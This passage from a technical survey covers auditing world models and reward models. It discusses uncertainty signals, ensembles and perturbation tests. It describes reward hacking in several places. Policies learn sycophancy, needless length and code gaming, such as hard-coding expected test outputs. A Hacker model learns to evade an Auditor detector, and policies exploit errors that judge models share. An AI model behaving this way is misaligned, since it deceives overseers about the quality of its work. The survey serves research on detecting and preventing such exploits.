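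These experiments show that missing data cause many hallucinations, but not that they cause all of them, because every experiment used a model of the same size. The main evidence for another cause is the work on selective planning by Abbas and colleagues, whose smaller networks could not follow a curve even where the data were dense. A map of data coverage would mark such inputs as safe even though the predictions there are wrong. An ensemble might also miss these errors, since several networks that are all too simple can settle on nearly the same wrong curve.

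A network that is too simple to model its environment accurately repeats the same errors on familiar inputs, so it can learn from the training data where they occur. Abbas and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the size of its own error along with the next state. They found that this detected errors that signals designed to detect missing data did not, and they suggested using both. Selective planning uses the model only where the estimated error is low.

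The AUROC scores in the table are also some evidence against low coverage being the only cause of failure. If it were, distance to the nearest neighbours in the data should predict failure well, but it scored only 0.731 for failed rollouts. However, this distance may be a poor measure of coverage, because two images can be close in pixels or in code and still differ in a detail that matters.

An auditor who can retrain the model can test directly why it fails in a given region. If adding data from that region reduces the error, too little data was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, but a larger model trained on the same data does better, the original model was too small. If neither helps, the input may be missing some information that determines the outcome.

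### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

An auditor may also want to know at which step a long rollout goes wrong, and disagreement has a specific weakness at this task. Berger and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 method for cutting rollouts short, tested disagreement on two versions of the recurrent world model used in Dreamer. This model predicts a compact code for the scene, and a policy can learn entirely from rollouts of these codes.

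They trained each version five times on each of four simulated tasks: a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a hopper and a walker. They also trained five small networks to predict the next code and measured the disagreement among them with the 2024 formula. For each training run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones, then ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. Over the five training runs, each comparison had 500 rollouts from familiar starts and 500 from unfamiliar ones.

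To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the code. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. Adding the decoder hardly changed how well the policies learned.

Disagreement began high from unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, while the error in body position kept growing. The error also grew from familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low throughout. When the model received real observations along the way, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar starts improved. The problem therefore arises when the model builds on its own predictions.

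The proposed explanation is that the model's predictions pull a rollout back towards states that were common in training. Suppose falls are rare in the training data and the cheetah is tipping over. Each predicted state may be slightly closer to a normal stride than the true state, until the rollout shows the cheetah running normally. All five networks predict a normal stride well, so they agree, even though the same actions leave the cheetah on its back in the simulator.

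This drift also inflates the predicted reward. In 5,000 rollouts per comparison from randomly chosen starts, the model systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that states that were common in training tended to come from a successful policy, so a rollout that drifts towards them appears to be doing well. A planner that relied on low disagreement would accept some of the most overrated plans.

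The evidence for the pull is less firm than that for the growing error. It comes from plots that project the codes into two dimensions and show the direction of each predicted step, using the best training run for each task. Berger and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and say readers should treat it as observation rather than a definitive finding. They also selected the unfamiliar starting states for having the highest disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement could be regression to the mean. That would not explain why the error also grew from familiar starts without any rise in disagreement.

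In a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, by contrast, rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement stayed high, so disagreement may be a better guide for that kind of model. The experiments did not include video models like Hansen and Wang's, so it is unclear whether those drift in the same way. For the recurrent models, an auditor can still use disagreement on single steps from real observations, but a low value 30 steps into a rollout is poor evidence that the rollout is accurate.

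### Measuring evidence and carrying doubt forward

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal that does not reset when a rollout returns to familiar states. Its method, the Lucid World Model (LucidWM), modifies world models that describe the next state with categorical variables, each taking one of K values. DreamerV3, for example, uses 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

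An ordinary model of this type outputs a probability for every value. LucidWM outputs an amount of evidence for every value. The proportions of the evidence determine which values the model predicts, and the total evidence S determines a number called doubt:

u = W / (W + S)

Wen and colleagues set the constant W to 2 for DreamerV3. If S is 198, the doubt u is 2/(198 + 2), or 0.01. If S is 2, it is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. The final prediction weights the proportions of the evidence by 1 − u and spreads the remaining u equally over all K values. An ordinary DreamerV3 always spreads 1% equally, which is equivalent to fixing S at 198 for every combination of state and action, including those it has never encountered.

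The usual alternative is entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Entropy can be low on an unfamiliar input, because a network can make a confident prediction with almost no relevant data, and high on a familiar input whose outcome is random.

Ordinary training does not determine S, because different totals can give the same prediction. Wen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero, so that evidence remains only where observed transitions support it. If a model kept a separate record for each state-action pair, S would equal the number of times that pair had occurred. Eight occurrences would give a doubt of 0.2, and none would give a doubt of 1. A neural network shares its parameters across pairs, so only experiments can show whether its S behaves like a count.

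Their analysis also implies that doubt does not fully separate missing data from randomness. With plenty of data, the penalty raises doubt to about K times the probability of the least likely value. If K is 3 and the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, doubt settles near 0.6 however much data the model has. A true count would bring it close to 0. The problem is smaller with 32 values, because at least one will often have a probability near 0.

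To carry doubt forward, LucidWM converts the doubt u at each step into a trust of roughly 1 − u and multiplies these values along the rollout. If trust is 0.95 at every step, the trust remaining after 15 steps is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. If doubt is instead 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and at its minimum of 0.01 at every other step, trust falls to 0.37 at step 4 and does not recover, even if every later state looks familiar. During training, the policy gives less weight to the model's predictions after trust has fallen.

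This addresses the drift that Berger and colleagues found only if doubt rises at some point. In their rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low. If doubt likewise stays at its minimum while error gradually builds up, the product stays at 1 and gives no warning.

#### Comparisons with other signals

Wen and colleagues compared doubt with 17 other signals on four world models, using 11 of the 17 in each of two tests. In one test, they trained a model in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and checked whether each signal was higher for frames of the new room than for familiar frames. The table gives the AUROC for doubt, three of the other signals, and the best of the others on each model. The novelty detector is a network trained to copy the output of a fixed random network, which it does badly on unfamiliar inputs.

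| World model | Doubt | Entropy | Novelty detector | Ensemble of five predictors | Best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Many of the other signals scored below 0.5, which means they were lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze. The room had familiar walls in a new layout, so each frame looked ordinary. The error in redrawing each frame scored between 0.05 and 0.09 on the three models where Wen and colleagues could measure it, so frames from the new room were almost always easier to redraw than frames from the rest of the maze. Some of these scores may therefore depend on how this one room looks, and the signals could rank differently in another room.

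The other test replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones and measured how much each signal rose. Doubt rose the most in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the margin varied widely. On OC-STORM's walker task, doubt rose by a factor of 5.62 and the best alternative by 4.37. On R2-Dreamer's version of the survival game Crafter, the factors were 1.15 and 1.14. These ratios show that a signal responds to strange actions, but not how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones.

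Neither test compares doubt with prediction error. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing whether the signals show where predictions fail in another experiment. They ranked the steps of 15-step rollouts by each signal, removed the worst fifth, and measured how much the average error fell. Later steps usually have larger errors, and removing the latest steps worked as well as using trust. To see what trust adds, they also ranked steps only against others at the same depth. Across ten runs on four tasks, using trust then cut the error by 11.0%, compared with 6.8% for the doubt of a single step and 3.6% for entropy. So trust gives some information about where predictions fail, but not much beyond what a step's depth gives.

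The level of doubt also does not measure how large the error is. Over one training run, the error at the first step fell almost 25-fold, while doubt fell only by about half, from 0.194 to 0.093. Doubt stayed highest at step 24, where the motion had become chaotic and no amount of training could make the prediction right. This is another kind of error that better coverage would not remove.

#### The falls and the maze

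The most striking result comes from 20 consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah. Wen and colleagues used familiar frames to set an alarm level for each signal. Doubt passed its level before every fall, by a median of four steps, while entropy never did. However, they do not report how often doubt passed its level during this test when no fall followed. Without that figure, the 20 successes are hard to interpret, because an alarm that was always on would also precede every fall.

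In the maze, the agent turned around whenever the model's uncertainty stayed above the alarm level for three frames, and 143 of its 145 turns happened inside rooms that the researchers had changed. In one run, this got the agent to its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. But one of the changes only repainted the walls without moving them. An alarm in that room shows that the input was unfamiliar, but it would be a false alarm if the model still correctly predicted where the agent could move.

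All of these results come from the team that designed LucidWM, and the 0.80 correlation comes from Hansen and Wang alone. Another group needs to repeat the analysis of the 20 falls and the comparisons with other signals, ideally counting false alarms and using prediction error as the target. LucidWM is also of limited use for auditing a finished model because it requires changing how the model is trained. When Wen and colleagues applied the doubt formula to ordinary models without retraining them, the scores in the maze test ranged from 0.24 to 0.75.

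### Detectors trained separately

An auditor who cannot retrain the world model can train a separate detector. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEND*, using about 500 recorded trajectories from the real environment, which in their tests was a simulator. They trained a small network to take the previous state and a noisy copy of the true next state, and to output the direction back towards the original. Given a world model's prediction, the trained network estimates how far it would have to move to become a realistic next state. They flagged the prediction as a hallucination if that distance was large. The method requires access to the world model's internal codes but no labelled failures.

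The detector scored an AUROC of 0.80 on a navigation task called Wall and 0.69 on another called PointMaze. A much simpler detector, which fitted a single normal distribution to valid states, scored 0.65 and 0.63. Alrasheed and colleagues counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so the scores do not show how well the method finds rare, severe failures.

The detector also indicates which part of an image is wrong. In long rollouts, the fifth of the image patches that it rated most suspicious contained more than 80% of the total error. An auditor could use this to see whether a model has misplaced the cube or only its shadow. However, moving the predictions in the direction the network indicated reduced the error by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze.

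The main limitation is that the detector recognises only unrealistic outcomes. If a gripper narrowly misses a cube and the world model shows a clean grasp, the predicted frame is a realistic next state for a slightly different action. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch such cases with a second network that inferred the action from the two states and compared it with the real one. It scored 0.49, no better than guessing. They think it might do better in environments with random outcomes, which they did not test.

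Novelty detectors measure how far the input is from the training data, without using the prediction. They take little compute and can help find scenes that were absent from the encoder's training data. But in these studies their results were mixed even as measures of unfamiliarity. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the novelty detectors used the state but not the action, so they could miss a familiar state paired with an action that the robot had never tried there. On DreamerV3, replacing the actions with random ones changed the distance to the nearest training states by no more than 7% in any of the four tasks.

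### Using a signal to choose real trials

Even a good signal produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a world model fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and an auditor sets a signal's threshold low enough to catch 90 of those failures. If the signal is normally distributed with the same spread for failures and successes, the AUROC determines how many of the 9,900 successes it also flags.

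| AUROC | Failures flagged | Sound inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that fail | Failures expected in 50 trials of flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 5,310 | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| 0.94 | 90 | 1,780 | 4.8% | 2.4 |

Fifty real trials on randomly chosen inputs would find 0.5 failures on average. The same number of trials on inputs flagged by a signal with an AUROC of 0.94 would find almost five times as many, but anyone who treated the flagged inputs as the region of failure would be wrong about 95% of them. A signal with an AUROC of 0.80 would flag more than half of all inputs.

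The ten failures below the threshold may be disproportionately important, because a policy that avoids flagged inputs will be more likely to encounter them. They may also follow a pattern, such as near misses that the model always predicts as clean grasps. An auditor should therefore use some of the trials to test inputs with a low signal, starting with those the policy visits most often. For long rollouts, the auditor should replay the actions on the real robot or in a trusted simulator and compare the late steps as well, even where every network in the ensemble agrees.

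## Can a reward model's scores or activations show where it fails?

Careful human judges can check only a small share of a reward model's scores, so auditors also need a warning signal that is easy to compute. Researchers have looked for one in the gap between two scores, in disagreement among several reward models, and in a single model's activations.

### Confidence in a single model's choice

A reward model's confidence in its choice is the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities, which was 0.82 for the gap of 1.5 in the Everest example. An auditor with black-box access can calculate this if the scores are visible. For a reward model that gives its verdict in text, *CAMEL* (2026) measures confidence as the absolute value of log(P(A)/P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose sharply with this quantity, although the test used pairs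 from the model's own training data.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. To compute its expected calibration error, an auditor sorts pairs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in the bin. Suppose one bin has 60 pairs, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 80%, and the other has 40 pairs, with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

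Rescaling a reward model's scores can make its calibration error small. *WildReward* (2026) used half of a benchmark to fit two constants that convert score gaps to confidence, and the calibration error on the other half was below 3%. But both halves came from the same distribution, and constants fitted on one distribution may be wrong for another.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) published an early study of this problem, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model trained on pairs of English summaries and machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the answers (the two summaries) or both into French, Spanish or German.

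| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without using the source text.

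Small changes to the answers reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With larger changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original answers. But a model can be well calibrated and still useless for choosing between two nonsensical answers if it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. LeVine and colleagues also warn that the original human preference may no longer apply to such damaged text. Slightly unfamiliar inputs are more worrying for an auditor because the model is overconfident on them, as it was on the translated answers.

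LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs with the energy score, which they borrowed from work on classifiers. For answers with scores a and b, it is

energy = −log(e^a + e^b)

Higher energy is supposed to mean that the input is less like the training data. The AUROC was 0.73 for translated answers, 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.77 when both were translated. Using energy this way makes sense for a classifier, whose outputs tend to rise on inputs that resemble its training examples, but a reward model's scores rise with the apparent quality of the answer. The Everest scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give an energy of −2.2. If the first answer had instead exploited an error and scored 6.0, the energy would be −6.0, and the pair would look more like the training data. Adding 100 to both scores would also lower the energy by 100 without changing the model's preference.

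Confidence has the same weakness on overrated answers. In the earlier best-of-n example, the reward model overrated a few answers by 10 points. A gap of 10 corresponds to a confidence of 0.99995, so confidence is highest on the choices that do the most harm. Confidence can still help an auditor decide which close calls to check. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent uncertain pairs to a more expensive language-model judge, which worked significantly better than sending random pairs at the same cost, although this method would never send the judge a pair on which the reward model is confidently wrong.

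### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble might catch a confident mistake if only one of its members makes it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models. For ensembles, it gives each answer an interval of the members' average score plus or minus β times their standard deviation. The ensemble counts as confident only if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. Suppose the correct Everest answer has an average score of 2.0, the wrong one has 0.5, and β is 2. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for each answer, the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1, so the ensemble is confident. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, the intervals overlap, so the ensemble is not confident.

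This lets us count the pairs on which the ensemble is confident and wrong. In *RewardUQ*, the results depended most on the model's size and initialization. Most earlier work started from a general language model and could have done better by starting from one already tuned for reward modelling.

An auditor can calculate disagreement from scores alone, but needs several models that score the same kind of answer. Training them takes the preference data and a lot of compute. Another method takes less compute by adding several small scoring networks to one language model, so that they all use its representation of the text.

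The scores also need a common zero, since two models can have identical preferences while one scores every answer 100 points higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Their experiment tested how much variety an ensemble needs. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed and, with it, the sample of training text. They then turned each language model into five reward models for each task, again varying only the seed. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two tasks, reward models built on different language models picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models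 built on the same language model agreed more, including about answers that reward models built on other language models rated much lower.

Ensembles of five reward models, each built on a different language model, worked best. Best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries. Under a different judge that had not been trained on those data, the policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking.

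Some failures persisted in every ensemble. In the assistant training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, as they were after training against three of the five members individually. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

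Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, if the data favour slightly longer summaries, every member may overrate summaries twice the usual length. A shared base model makes this worse, because members that represent a list or a false claim similarly are likely to score it similarly.

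#### Why disagreement cannot detect a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this mathematically. Suppose each of J models makes an error c that they all share plus an independent error u of its own. Once their scores are on a common scale,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second formula, for expected disagreement, omits the shared error c. For five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the average score has an error variance of 1.02 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the error variance falls to 0.2 while the expected disagreement rises to 0.8, so an auditor who chose the ensemble with lower disagreement would choose the less accurate one.

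No calculation on an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all its models share. If all five models overrate an answer by 3 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and the models had made no shared error. The auditor needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell the two cases apart.

When the models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of n models is only as precise as the average of

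n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one set of tests, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned judge, and any error of that judge looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so 1.5 could be too low. Finding a better learned judge is difficult. Two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

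GSM8K problems have known answers, so they allow a cleaner test. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab compared every ensemble that could be drawn from five reward models. Using all five instead of one raised the share of problems where the selected answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The small language model solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so these figures may not hold for a more capable model.

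Newer language-model judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges by giving five open models two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

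Wrong reference labels could explain part of this. These judges disagreed with the labels on about 8% of pairs. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the judges were all right on those pairs, a quarter of each judge's apparent errors would be shared because of the labels. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did models with the same developer or base architecture.

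Adding five weaker open judges to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, while the three judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. An auditor therefore has to measure accuracy and shared errors separately, and Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this on a small set of trusted examples.

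Training a policy against several judge models can reveal errors the judges share, even when nobody has measured those errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve GSM8K problems with the judges' combined judgement as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

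### A detector trained on known exploits

A reward model reduces thousands of activations to one score, and the discarded information may help distinguish a good answer from one that exploits the model. An auditor needs at least grey-box access to use that information.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two networks against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring answers. The Auditor is a smaller network that takes the activations just before the reward model's final score as input and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The Hacker receives the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, along with the usual KL penalty. An Auditor probability of 0.1 lowers the Hacker's reward by about 1.15 points, while a probability of 0.9 lowers it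 by only 0.05. As the Hacker learns to evade detection, the Auditor trains on its new answers and on stored older ones that were hard to detect.

The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that annotators preferred and that also passed a separate check for the task. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good too, so Beigi and colleagues use a formula to choose the examples of exploits:

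S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, as a multiple of the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 2.0, the rejected answer 0.5 and the Hacker's answer 3.5, G is (3.5 − 2.0)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 1. C is near 1 if moving from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer changes the activations in nearly the same direction as moving from the rejected answer to the preferred one. With G = 1, an answer with C = 0.9 has S = 0.1, while one with C = 0.2 has S = 0.8 and is a stronger candidate for an exploit.

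The study covered three kinds of exploit. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Length bias rewards needlessly long answers. In code gaming, the policy makes a program pass its tests without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Among answers scoring above 0.85, the scores of genuine answers and exploits overlapped, but the two groups separated along the direction from rejected to preferred answers.

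| Exploit | Genuine answers above 0.85 | Exploits above 0.85 | Share that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

For code gaming, the separation is based on only two genuine answers. The shares also depend on the mix of answers in the sample, so they do not measure how often a high-scoring answer is an exploit in ordinary use.

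A larger test used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all scoring above 0.85. Their average scores were nearly identical, at 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

Because C was used to choose training examples, the Auditor might have learned only to measure C. Beigi and colleagues tested this by leaving C out, which lowered the average AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.78. They also built a test in which the exploits moved in the preferred direction and the genuine answers did not. The full Auditor still scored 0.79, while a detector based on the direction alone fell to 0.43. The Auditor may still have learned partly to recognise which source wrote an answer, because the genuine training examples came from the preference data and the exploits came from the Hacker.

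Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies using the Auditor, multiplying each score by A² or A³ so that suspected exploits received little reward. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a comparison with the average score of several reward models.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | Ensemble average | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
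| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 219 | 157 |
| Gamed programs | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

The ensemble removed about half of the increase in sycophancy, while the Auditor removed nearly all of it. Code gaming remained almost five times as common as before training, even with the Auditor.

#### Does the detector find new kinds of exploit?

Beigi and colleagues tested Auditors on kinds of exploit that the Auditors had not seen in training. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to the 0.82 and 0.79 of Auditors trained on the exploit they were tested on. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.84 for an Auditor trained and tested on code gaming.

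Exploits generalized more easily than the ability to detect them. Training a Hacker only on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, but an Auditor trained only on sycophancy scored 0.58 at detecting code gaming. Using that Auditor during training reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. However, an ordinary KL penalty achieved almost the same reduction in the main Llama-2-7B experiments, from 60.8% to 47.9%, so the Auditor may have contributed little.

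The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained also did much worse on new kinds of lie. Someone auditing a reward model can reasonably use such a detector to look for more examples of a known exploit or a similar one, but a low alarm rate is weak evidence that no other exploits exist. Beigi and colleagues also note that their method may miss exploits that move the activations in the preferred direction, as well as faults in the preference data. If annotators consistently preferred confident false answers, the Auditor's examples of genuine quality could include such answers, unless the separate check caught them.

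### A warning that needs no known exploits

Activations can also be used to flag unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's activations on answers sampled from a chatbot. As in the novelty detectors for world models, a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike those seen in training. Training the network requires prompts and access to the reward model's activations, but no human labels or examples of exploits.

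They trained the network on answers to GSM8K problems, then chose one of 512 answers by the highest reward model score, the lowest prediction error, or the score minus a penalty for the error. The table gives the share of chosen answers that were correct. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning problems.

| Test | Score alone | Prediction error alone | Both |
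|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The prediction error stayed useful on prompts unlike those in the network's training data. On both new tests, choosing responses by prediction error alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's scores. Using the reward model's activations also mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the network to predict a random network's outputs instead, choosing by prediction error alone gave 72.9% accuracy on GSM8K.

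These results measure how good the chosen answers were, not how often the signal correctly identified a reward model error. A low prediction error means that an answer is typical of the chatbot, and typical answers may often be correct on problems it can solve. The signal can also penalise an excellent but unusual answer. It tends to miss common chatbot mistakes that the reward model also makes. For example, if the chatbot usually says that water boils at 100 °C on Everest and the reward model scores that wrong answer highly, the prediction error will probably be low.

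## How can a reward model be tested under chosen changes to its inputs?

In a perturbation test, an auditor changes one feature of an input, keeps the rest as fixed as possible, and measures how the model's output changes. If a reward model becomes less sure that 70 °C is a better answer than 100 °C when the auditor adds a typo to the Everest question, the typo caused the change. The auditor needs no new human judgements as long as the typo doesn't change which answer is better.

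*reWordBench* (2025) made such changes to reward models' inputs to check whether the models' high benchmark scores came partly from overfitting. One change, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better of two programs, which doesn't affect how the program runs. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy even under small changes, and some did significantly worse than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, including to other kinds of change.

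Accuracy changes only when the model reverses a preference, so a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 does not affect it. Reward Auditor, developed by Zang and colleagues, measures the fall in confidence and tests whether chance could explain it.

### Measuring a loss of confidence

The auditor starts with pairs of answers for which people's preference is known. Confidence here means the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the answer people preferred, so it is below 0.5 when the model prefers the other one. The auditor computes it for each pair before and after the change, then subtracts. Here are four pairs with invented numbers:

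| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.03 |

Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation between easy and hard pairs. The effect size and the test statistic t are then

effect size = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

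t = effect size × √(number of pairs)

The mean difference in the table is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.047, so the effect size is 0.64 and t is 1.28. A positive effect size means the model's confidence fell.

The effect size depends on how consistent the drop in confidence is as well as how large it is. A change that lowers confidence by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has an effect size of 1. A change that lowers it by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, has an effect size of only 0.33, although the average drop is ten times as large.

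Zang and colleagues define a reward model as suitable under a change if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m. But their decision rule compares m with the effect size, which isn't a probability. An auditor who can accept a fall of five percentage points should therefore check the mean difference directly instead of setting m to 0.05.

### Could the loss be chance?

If the change had no systematic effect, a gain of 0.08 on the Everest pair would have been as likely as a loss of 0.08. The auditor can simulate this by giving each difference a random sign and recalculating t. After repeating this B times, the auditor counts the number of times c that the random t was at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

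p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 999 random versions reach the real value, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real result as one of the possible results, so p cannot be zero.

With four pairs, there are only 16 combinations of signs, and three of them give a t at least as large as the observed one. The probability of getting a t this large by chance is therefore 3/16, or about 0.19, so the losses in the table are weak evidence despite the large effect size. The same effect size across 129 pairs would give a t of 7.3, which would almost never occur by chance.

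Zang and colleagues chose this sign-flipping test because the differences in confidence often did not follow a normal distribution, which the ordinary t-test assumes. Flipping signs assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely when the change has no effect. Skewed differences can violate this assumption even if their average is zero, although this matters less with a hundred or more pairs.

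### Controlling false discoveries

Zang and colleagues tested each reward model under ten changes. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 for a given model would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Across 26 models, or 260 tests, the expected number of false alarms would be 13.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported problems that are false alarms. With L tests and a target rate α, the auditor finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are at or below αk/L, and reports the problems with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the five changes to answers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.024 and 0.20, and the five changes to prompts all have p-values above 0.20. With α = 0.05, the limit for k = 3 is 0.015, and three p-values meet it. The limit for k = 4 is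 0.020, which only three p-values meet, and no larger k qualifies, so the auditor reports three problems.

Real problems may be more common among changes to answers than among changes to prompts. The grouped version of the procedure therefore gives each test its own limit,

αk / (L × w)

where w is the estimated probability that the change has no effect. If w is 0.5 for changes to answers and 1 for changes to prompts, the limit for answers at k = 4 rises to 0.040. The p-value of 0.024 now meets it, and the auditor reports four problems.

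The mathematical guarantee for this version is weak with so few tests. The theorem that Zang and colleagues cite bounds the false discovery rate by α plus several correction terms. With ten tests, one of those terms is at least 34%, so the bound is at least 39% when α is 5%. The real rate may be much lower than this bound.

### Results for 26 reward models

The preference pairs came from *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. The table shows the results for chat, with the median effect size across all 26 reward models.

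| Change | Models with a significant loss | Median effect size |
|---|---|---|
| **To the prompt** | | |
| Quotation marks for emphasis | 2 | 0.05 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.02 |
| Random username at the end | 12 | 0.16 |
| Random web link at the end | 13 | 0.20 |
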